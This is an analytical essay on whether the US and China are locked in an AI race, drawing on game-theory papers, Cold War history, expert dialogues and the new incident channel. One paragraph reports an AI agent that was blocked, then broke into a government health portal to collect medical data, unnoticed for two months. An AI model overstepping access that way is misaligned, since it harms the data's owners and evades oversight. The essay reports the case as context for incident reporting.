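*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, a state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on expert surveys. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

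The formulas give two thresholds for the case where two states are exactly level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about how to build superintelligence. Each state will pause if the other does when C is at least about 1.6, but will pause alone only when C is at least about 8.9. Between those values, both would like a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this a trust game.

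A clear lead changes the leader's choice more than the follower's. If the leader would have a 95 percent chance of winning with both states pausing, it can reasonably pause whatever its rival does. The follower will join it only if C is at least about 3.9, because the loser of a winner-takes-all race gets nothing even if the outcome is safe. In the example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, the weaker state could let its rival win because it still got half the value of a safe success. Telling a country that it is far behind may therefore persuade it to stop only if it can accept losing.

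Roussel and colleagues left out uncertainty about the size of the gap. They conjecture, following the 2013 model, that more uncertainty would make a pause easier to sustain. But in a trust game each state also needs to know whether the other will pause, and secrecy makes that harder to find out.

### Seeing a rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied that problem with two firms. Both firms advance a technology at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. It also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but that risk disappears once both have stopped.

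If each firm is rational, knows the other is, and sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other has stopped. Each knows this about the other, so either can stop first and expect its rival to follow.

Now suppose each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger remains. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping alone, and both may race until disaster strikes, though they might still both stop.

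In one version of the model, endless racing can sustain itself when the rate at which news arrives is below

rα ÷ (λ − α + β).

Here r is how heavily the firms discount the future, α is how fast progress raises a firm's own profits, β is how fast it lowers the rival's, and λ is the rate at which racing leads to disaster. The paper's example sets r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, which makes the threshold 1/15. With those numbers, two firms that trust each other don't need especially fast detection. Racing would bring disaster after one unit of time on average, but news of a stop could take up to 15 units on average before endless racing became self-sustaining.

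Trust here means the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational, as opposed to a "crazy" type that never stops. It doesn't mean believing the rival is honest or friendly. When trust is low enough, no rational firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With more trust, the firms may either stop together or race forever, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises further.

Faster detection can at first make stopping harder. Two firms might be willing to stop together at an agreed moment, but each can instead carry on until it sees that the other has stopped. The sooner a firm can see this, the less it loses by waiting, and the more tempted it is to wait.

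For example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and the other numbers are as before. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. If it arrives faster still, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow. Even with instant detection, though, two rational firms could have up to a 30 percent chance of racing forever. (Stopping is possible with so little trust only because racing brings disaster so quickly in this example.)

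Fudenberg and Koh mention in a footnote that the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Americans who say that China will never slow down, whatever the danger, are in effect describing the crazy type. But a government might also carry on because it thinks the risk is small, which would be rational given its beliefs. One could find out whether it thinks so by asking its scientists and officials what they expect to go wrong.

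In this model, the information that matters is whether a rival has stopped, and few of today's sources would show that. An open-weight release shows what a company had finished building some time ago. Satellite images show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. A foreign engineer who knew the staff would be much more likely to notice a stop, but the restrictions on travel and joint work have made such people harder to find.

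*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper, from September, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and there is danger only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Two firms with equal technology earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the effective risk of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where α − β is the rate at which joint progress at top speed raises both firms' profits. If that rate is 0.2 a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the risk has to be at least about 0.1 a year. When the risk is too low, the firms race; when it is high enough, keeping pace is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies; in between, both are possible.

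They then suppose that a firm can hide a new capability until release. This makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is the clearest case in these models for sharing information about AI, and it also applies to the AI systems outsiders know least about, those that companies have built but not released.

The firms in the September paper care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also considered the harm to society. Governments have more reason than companies to consider that harm, so they might be willing to slow down at a lower level of risk.

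### Warnings that rivals can read

Information meant to make AI safer can also tell a rival that it is falling behind. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, published in November, works out when this would make a rival speed up. (Haotian Ding is an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, and is not the Jeffrey Ding who writes ChinAI.)

In this model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous ability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning helps other people defend themselves but does not directly reveal how advanced the laboratory is. A rival can still infer that the laboratory is probably advanced, because advanced laboratories are more likely to make such discoveries. That gives the rival a reason to hurry, although the proof of danger is a reason not to. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they withhold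 warnings more often.

In an example with invented numbers, a rival speeds up after 61 percent of public warnings, but the warnings still reduce the chance of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points because defenders act on them. If an outside body pays laboratories much more to publish, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises by about 0.08 points. If a confidential channel to the defenders is added in the first case, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the risk falls by about 0.16 points. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows only that public warnings can either raise or lower the risk.

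Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was such a warning, although it also reported the model's test results. The Chinese analyst who compared the model to a Gatling gun took the announcement as news about who was ahead. Haotian Ding found no public evidence that it changed OpenAI's release schedule. But news of a rival's progress evidently can change what a company works on. OpenAI has said that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

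A confidential channel is easier to imagine inside one country than between two. American companies can tell Washington about a flaw without telling each other. If the flaw is in software that Chinese hospitals and banks also use, they need the warning too, but warning them would also reveal to Beijing what American AI can do.

### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a simple race game played by 338 people recruited online. Players were paired as rival companies and repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a company one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the sixth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end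 won a large prize.

Unsafe choices also increased the risk that the winner would lose everything. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30 percent risk after winning.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, so their findings are less certain than a confirmed prediction would be.

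The clearest pattern was imitation. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the other had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of falling behind was in the opposite direction.

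The experiment also can't show how secrecy would affect players, because they could always see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk. If players copied what they saw, hiding an Unsafe choice might have prevented some imitation, but it might equally have made players assume their rivals were choosing Unsafe. A new version in which some pairs could not see each other's progress would test this directly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a rerun of the game with language models, which adopted more extreme policies than the human players.

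Members of the public playing for small sums are poor stand-ins for the heads of AI companies. Players could not inspect a rival, negotiate a pause or harm anyone outside the game. Still, the results somewhat support the idea that people take risks because a competitor does, even when they don't especially like risk.

### The missile gap and the German bomb

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but in 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that Soviet openness might have prevented a dangerous race.

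That is doubtful, because the United States added over nine-tenths of the missiles it had by 1965 after learning it was ahead. By then the missiles had supporters in the air force, Congress and the companies that built them, and officials wanted a large lead for its own sake.

Khrushchev also had a reason to keep the secret, since his bluff worked only while Americans could not count his missiles. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Some historians think this disclosure helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year. If they are right, accurate information led the weaker side to take a greater risk, as it can in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

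The launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast is a simpler case of news speeding up a race. Washington had underestimated the Soviet programme and had not given its own a high priority. The launch corrected that error, and President Eisenhower responded by pushing the American programme forward. The first American satellite was in orbit less than four months later.

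Fear of a German atomic bomb is the best historical case for the idea that ignorance drives a race. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. The same fear led other scientists who had fled Europe to join the American project, and helped justify risks. The physicist Edward Teller worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but Teller was not fully reassured until after the first test.

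In late 1944 Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American atomic bomb project continued. Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos soon afterwards, and almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the government had spent heavily on the project, was still at war with Japan and was thinking about the Soviet Union.

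Good information might have mattered much more in 1939, when there was no large project to stop. But it would have been very hard to get, because even physicists didn't know how difficult the bomb would be to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that early estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 American and British officials had a much clearer idea, and the race had become more decisive.

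Both cases suggest that information is most useful before a government commits itself. The largest AI companies may already be past that point, because leaving their data centres idle would cost them just as much even if the news about China were reassuring.

### Which assumptions fit the United States and China

Analysts disagree most about how decisive the contest is. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a winner-takes-all race in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running.

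The record so far fits low decisiveness better, since Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones and no release has settled the contest. A lead could become much more decisive if AI systems start designing their own successors, because an advantage of a few months might then keep growing. Public information that could be helpful today could therefore become dangerous later, when people would think they needed it most.

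Governments act on how decisive they think the race is. When President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", he described a race with very high decisiveness and enmity. Officials who believe this have a reason to cut corners against a close rival, even if a small lead is worth little. If they are wrong, learning more about Chinese models would not change their minds, because their mistake is about what AI can do for the country that gets it first.

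In the race models, both sides also get the same kind of information, but in practice Americans can test China's best released AI systems far more easily than Chinese researchers can test American ones. Chinese officials know they are behind but may not know how far. In the race models, a weak competitor in that position is the most likely to gamble.

The models also leave out states' ability to limit each other's capabilities. Washington can limit China's by refusing to sell it chips, as members of Congress urged after DeepSeek's success. A government that learns a rival is close may therefore try to hold the rival back before considering cuts to its own safety tests. This could preserve some caution at home, but it would also remove some of the contact that had produced the information.

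All the models assume that a disaster would hurt both sides, but the evidence on how seriously each side takes that risk is uneven. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but they rely largely on open letters, American opinion polls and new safety institutes. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. In most of these models, how Xi Jinping and his advisers weigh losing control against falling behind would matter more than estimating the gap a month more precisely, but it is much harder to find out.

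The least realistic assumption may be that there are only two players, since companies also compete with others in their own country. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a critical market size, firms will race to AGI even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. An American company in that position could learn that every Chinese laboratory had closed and still face an American rival.

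## What official and unofficial talks have restored

As joint research fell and trade restrictions grew, some Americans and Chinese began meeting to compare their views of AI. The best-documented example is a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials of two countries. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held the first round in October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The two governments met about AI much less often, in Geneva in May 2024 and then not again until September 2026.

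### Inside the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Several members described the dialogue at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The idea for the dialogue came up at a conference in Beijing in July 2019. The Americans feared that if each country built up military AI without talking to the other, misunderstandings could lead to a conflict neither wanted. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, now leads the American team. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts. A foundation set up by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest pays for the meetings, which have taken place in third countries and, during the pandemic, online.

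For the first few years the teams published nothing. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said this privacy built trust, as did the dinners and side conversations. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If each side believes the other doesn't know about these failures and is taking no precautions, both have a reason to cut corners. After reading the Chinese memos, the Americans could no longer say their counterparts didn't understand the technology. Meserole believes this helped them argue against people who wanted to rush military AI into service.

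This is the most direct testimony that contact corrected the kind of mistake that can speed up a race. But it comes from one of the dialogue's founders, and he did not name any weapon that was delayed or decision that changed.

The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began with short scenarios, such as an AI-enabled weapon used by accident. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country was China and which was the United States. When the teams later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Each team proposed some of the scenarios, and Schneider said the choices showed which dangers each team worried about most. She said the games also showed where the two teams misread each other, but she gave no examples.

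Third, the teams wrote a shared glossary. They first published it in August 2024 and have now issued three reports on terminology. The five official nuclear powers needed ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said the teams wanted to find out why their definitions of "meaningful human control" differed, as well as to agree on one. Such differences could matter in a crisis. For example, an American officer might say that a weapon is under human control, meaning only that someone approved the target area an hour earlier. A Chinese officer who thinks a person must approve each shot would take this as a much stronger assurance than it is.

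### How much the members could learn

The moderator, Ryan Hass of Brookings, had the impression that the Chinese members were more sceptical about AGI. Dong put this down partly to Chinese philosophy, which treats intelligence as something people accumulate through experience, and partly to investors who want quick returns. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies said he did not believe current methods would lead to AGI. But Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, said some Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming and that the debate in China was fierce. An American who heard only Lu could have mistaken his opinion for the Chinese view. By June 2026 Lu was writing that AGI had become an issue "of paramount strategic importance".

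The members knew less about the two armed forces, or at least could say less. The dialogue had met 11 times when a journalist asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI compared. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military, and that the United States had published policies on the subject while the group was still waiting for China to do so.

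People who volunteer for such meetings are also likely to be less suspicious than their colleagues already, and nobody seems to have tested whether they predict the other country's behaviour any better. Two small teams cannot replace the thousands of American students who no longer study in China, or the engineers who used to work in foreign laboratories. Most of the speakers in January 2025 were scholars of security and international relations, who could explain what Chinese strategists fear but probably could not say whether Alibaba's latest training run had failed.

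Scientists also meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among its leaders. In Beijing the following March, participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Each side learned from this that prominent researchers in the other country shared the same worry, but not whether companies in either country would respect the limit.

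### What reached the two governments

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had already found they agreed on this, and Forrest credited the teams' work with helping to bring about the presidents' agreement.

The dialogue's influence is hard to separate from that of other events. The United States, Britain and France had all adopted the principle for their own forces in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China first agreed to it in Lima. Chinese members of the dialogue may have helped bring this about by explaining the idea at home, but Xi could also have decided that he was giving up very little by agreeing.

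Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to extend the principle to other nuclear powers and possibly to other strategic weapons. He accepts that verification is a serious obstacle and that neither side is likely to open its nuclear systems to the other soon. Because neither government can inspect the software in the other's command centres, each has to take the other's word that it is keeping the promise in the Lima statement.

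### The official talks

Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides wanted to discuss different things, and no second round followed. President Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in the autumn of 2025, and according to Sun, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI.

The two governments agreed to restart formal talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the agreement on 19 May but gave no date or agenda. Officials discussed AI alongside trade on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, about 28 months after the Geneva talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges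 as candid and constructive.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also negotiates with China over tariffs, now led the American side. This gives the talks a senior sponsor who often sees his Chinese counterparts, but it also means that a trade dispute, such as one over soybeans, could delay discussion of dangerous software.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi and Trump agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own account. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items.

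ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. In the American version the two countries "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese version they agreed to establish it. The next exchange would take place "by" November in the American version, which allows for an earlier meeting, and "in" November in the Chinese version.

The two sides also use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese text refers only to AI. A Chinese official who took "SI incidents" in the usual sense of superintelligence might think the channel did not cover today's models.

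Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough to report, or what a notice would contain. In talks before the summit, the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but a government has considerable freedom to decide which incidents qualify. In mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

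The Chinese side seems to have wanted to settle these questions next. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people close to the negotiations and reported that time had been short in September and that the details would wait until November. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists some of those details: which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. It also proposes common grades of risk, since two governments that disagree about what counts as a serious loss of control will not report the same events.

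The article also calls for more countries to have a say. On 28 September the foreign ministry stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had ruled this out, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The two governments agreed to talk but disagreed about whether the talks should lead to global governance.

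### Did the November round take place?

On 11 November several news outlets reported that Bessent had announced the launch of the dialogue. Sputnik's Chinese service, for example, quoted him as saying the United States had begun a new round of talks with China at Trump's direction. He said this in a speech the evening before to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Treasury published the prepared text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He was describing a process already under way and what he hoped would happen next, not a meeting that had just taken place.

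Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to create a direct channel for alerts. In early October Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, had told China Central Television that he understood the channel was already running. Bessent's wording a month later suggests that it was not yet running when Rudd spoke.

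Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about the risks of AI and keep AI under human control. Neither Xinhua's account nor Reuters' report of Bessent's television interview about the trip the next day mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a caption to an article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as set for November. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that the round took place. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange.

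Bessent did report one result, that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence, he also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would include a ship's automatic defence against a missile. Either version would go much further than the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi called for military AI to be developed prudently and responsibly but promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell whether Trump and Xi agreed on the broad version, the narrow one or neither.

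### What an alert could tell the other side

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. China Central Television described a case in which an OpenAI agent was blocked while collecting Australian medical data in June 2026 and then broke into a government health portal. OpenAI did not notice until a review in August, and it told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese and the channel had existed, the US government would have had nothing to report for the first two months.

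A government may also prefer to keep quiet. In the same programme, a CNN journalist said that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and that US forces were about to act on the error when an officer checked the report. If the ship had been Chinese, an early explanation could have calmed Beijing, but Washington would have had to admit that its officers had nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake.

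Officials and journalists have compared the new channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963. That line carried written messages between leaders who had come close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis the year before and badly wanted to avoid another crisis. The American and Chinese armed forces also have a telephone link, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, though a memorandum cannot guarantee that either side will answer a call.

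Within these limits, a channel could still prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If a faulty Chinese AI agent disrupted an American hospital, a prompt message from Beijing naming the agent and explaining how to block it would be some evidence that Beijing had not ordered an attack. The message would be much more useful than a general assurance of good intentions because American engineers could test the advice within an hour.

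### What needs verification

Talks work best for information that people have little reason to falsify or that the other side can quickly confirm. Definitions are the easiest to exchange, while statements about intentions are harder to trust, because a government that meant to race would also deny it. Members of a long dialogue can compare what the same people say over several years and notice when their explanations change, which is better evidence than a single speech. But officials can also deceive scholars in their own country.

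No conversation can establish how much compute a country has or what it is training. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 2.8 million chip hours, and Huawei's Horinger site has the computing power of about 81,000 comparable chips, by Epoch AI's central estimate. If the whole site could work on one model as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips did, it could repeat that run in

2.8 million ÷ 81,000 ≈ 35 hours.

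Analysts with weekly satellite photographs of a data center would see its cooling fans turning before and after a training run, and could miss the run itself. To check a promise not to train models above a certain size, inspectors would need reliable records from the chips or access to the buildings. Either would expose much of what a company most wants to hide. Unreleased models are even harder to check, because the weights fit on a few storage drives and the company can deny that the model exists.

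Lu Chuanying saw earlier talks on cyberspace as a warning. Governments spent years agreeing on how a responsible state should behave, he said, but had no technical means of checking compliance, so they ended up accusing one another of breaking the rules. In September 2015, for example, Xi and President Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, and they set up a hotline. The American security company FireEye saw Chinese intrusions fall, but the fall had begun more than a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise.

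### Safety research that rivals could share

Scientists could work together on the missing tools. In April 2025 Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, including several AI policy specialists at Oxford, published *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. The two areas that looked suitable were research on verifying claims about AI and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling risks.

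Verification research carries less risk than most because it doesn't have to make anyone's model more capable. The two sides could use an old model that both already have to develop, and try to break, a method for proving the size of a training run. Each would learn how far to trust the method without seeing the other's best work. But one side could find a flaw and keep it secret, so neither could rely on the other's word that the method was sound.

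Two governments can safely compare some methods of testing AI models, such as how many times to repeat a test or how to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Sharing the test questions may be dangerous, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains much of what a weapon-maker would want to know. A rival could also learn from the results what the model can do. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could be safe or dangerous, depending on which information it covers.

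The obvious people to do this work do not belong to the same body. When government AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024, its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. No Chinese institution belonged. China had no obvious counterpart at the time, and the one that Chinese institutions founded in February 2025 has not joined. If a Chinese institute had been a member when British and American testers examined Kimi K3, it could have questioned their method or shared its own test results for the model.

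Members of the network share findings partly because they are allies or close partners, and some might share less if a Chinese institute took part. They could still invite Chinese testers to exercises on published models, which involve little secret information. Abiri's article in Caixin proposes that the governments also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would require each side to describe its own rules, most of which are already public.

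### The case against talking

Some American critics think Beijing uses talks to buy time, and they have some evidence. After trade negotiations in the autumn of 2025, Washington suspended for a year a new rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. In September 2026 Trump and Xi endorsed an extension of what those negotiations had produced. But China had suspended some of its own controls on rare earths in return, so the delay was part of a bargain. The AI talks also did not stop Washington from tightening controls. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

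Chinese commentators are suspicious too. Asia Times (2026) reports that when the plan for talks became public in July 2026, state media and others claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was getting ahead. They also predicted that the United States would tighten its controls anyway, which it did. Xiao Qian said in 2025 that new sanctions made even the unofficial dialogue harder to hold. People in China who have just lost access to chips are unlikely to believe that the United States wants only to discuss safety.

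Some kinds of exchange are more likely to leak secrets than others. Most members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have no access to unreleased models, so they have little to leak, but this also limits what they can learn from each other. Engineers from the leading companies could teach each other far more, but would need much stricter rules about what to discuss. The risk from an incident alert is somewhere between the two, because it may reveal a weakness in the model or in the system the model damaged.

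The complaint that talks produce only statements is the hardest to answer. After seven years of unofficial meetings and more than two years of occasional official ones, the public results are three reports on terms, a sentence about nuclear weapons, a channel without published rules and Bessent's account of a broader promise. Washington would not have learned about DeepSeek from any of these, nor would Beijing have learned what Anthropic had built. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

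Defenders of the talks can reply that they require few resources and put people in touch before a crisis leads to accusations. Xiao argues that scholars should do preparatory work on subjects that governments are not ready to discuss. The glossary is useful preparation because officials who want to define an incident can start from it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A published definition of an incident, with a deadline for reporting one, would be better evidence of progress than another general statement about human control.
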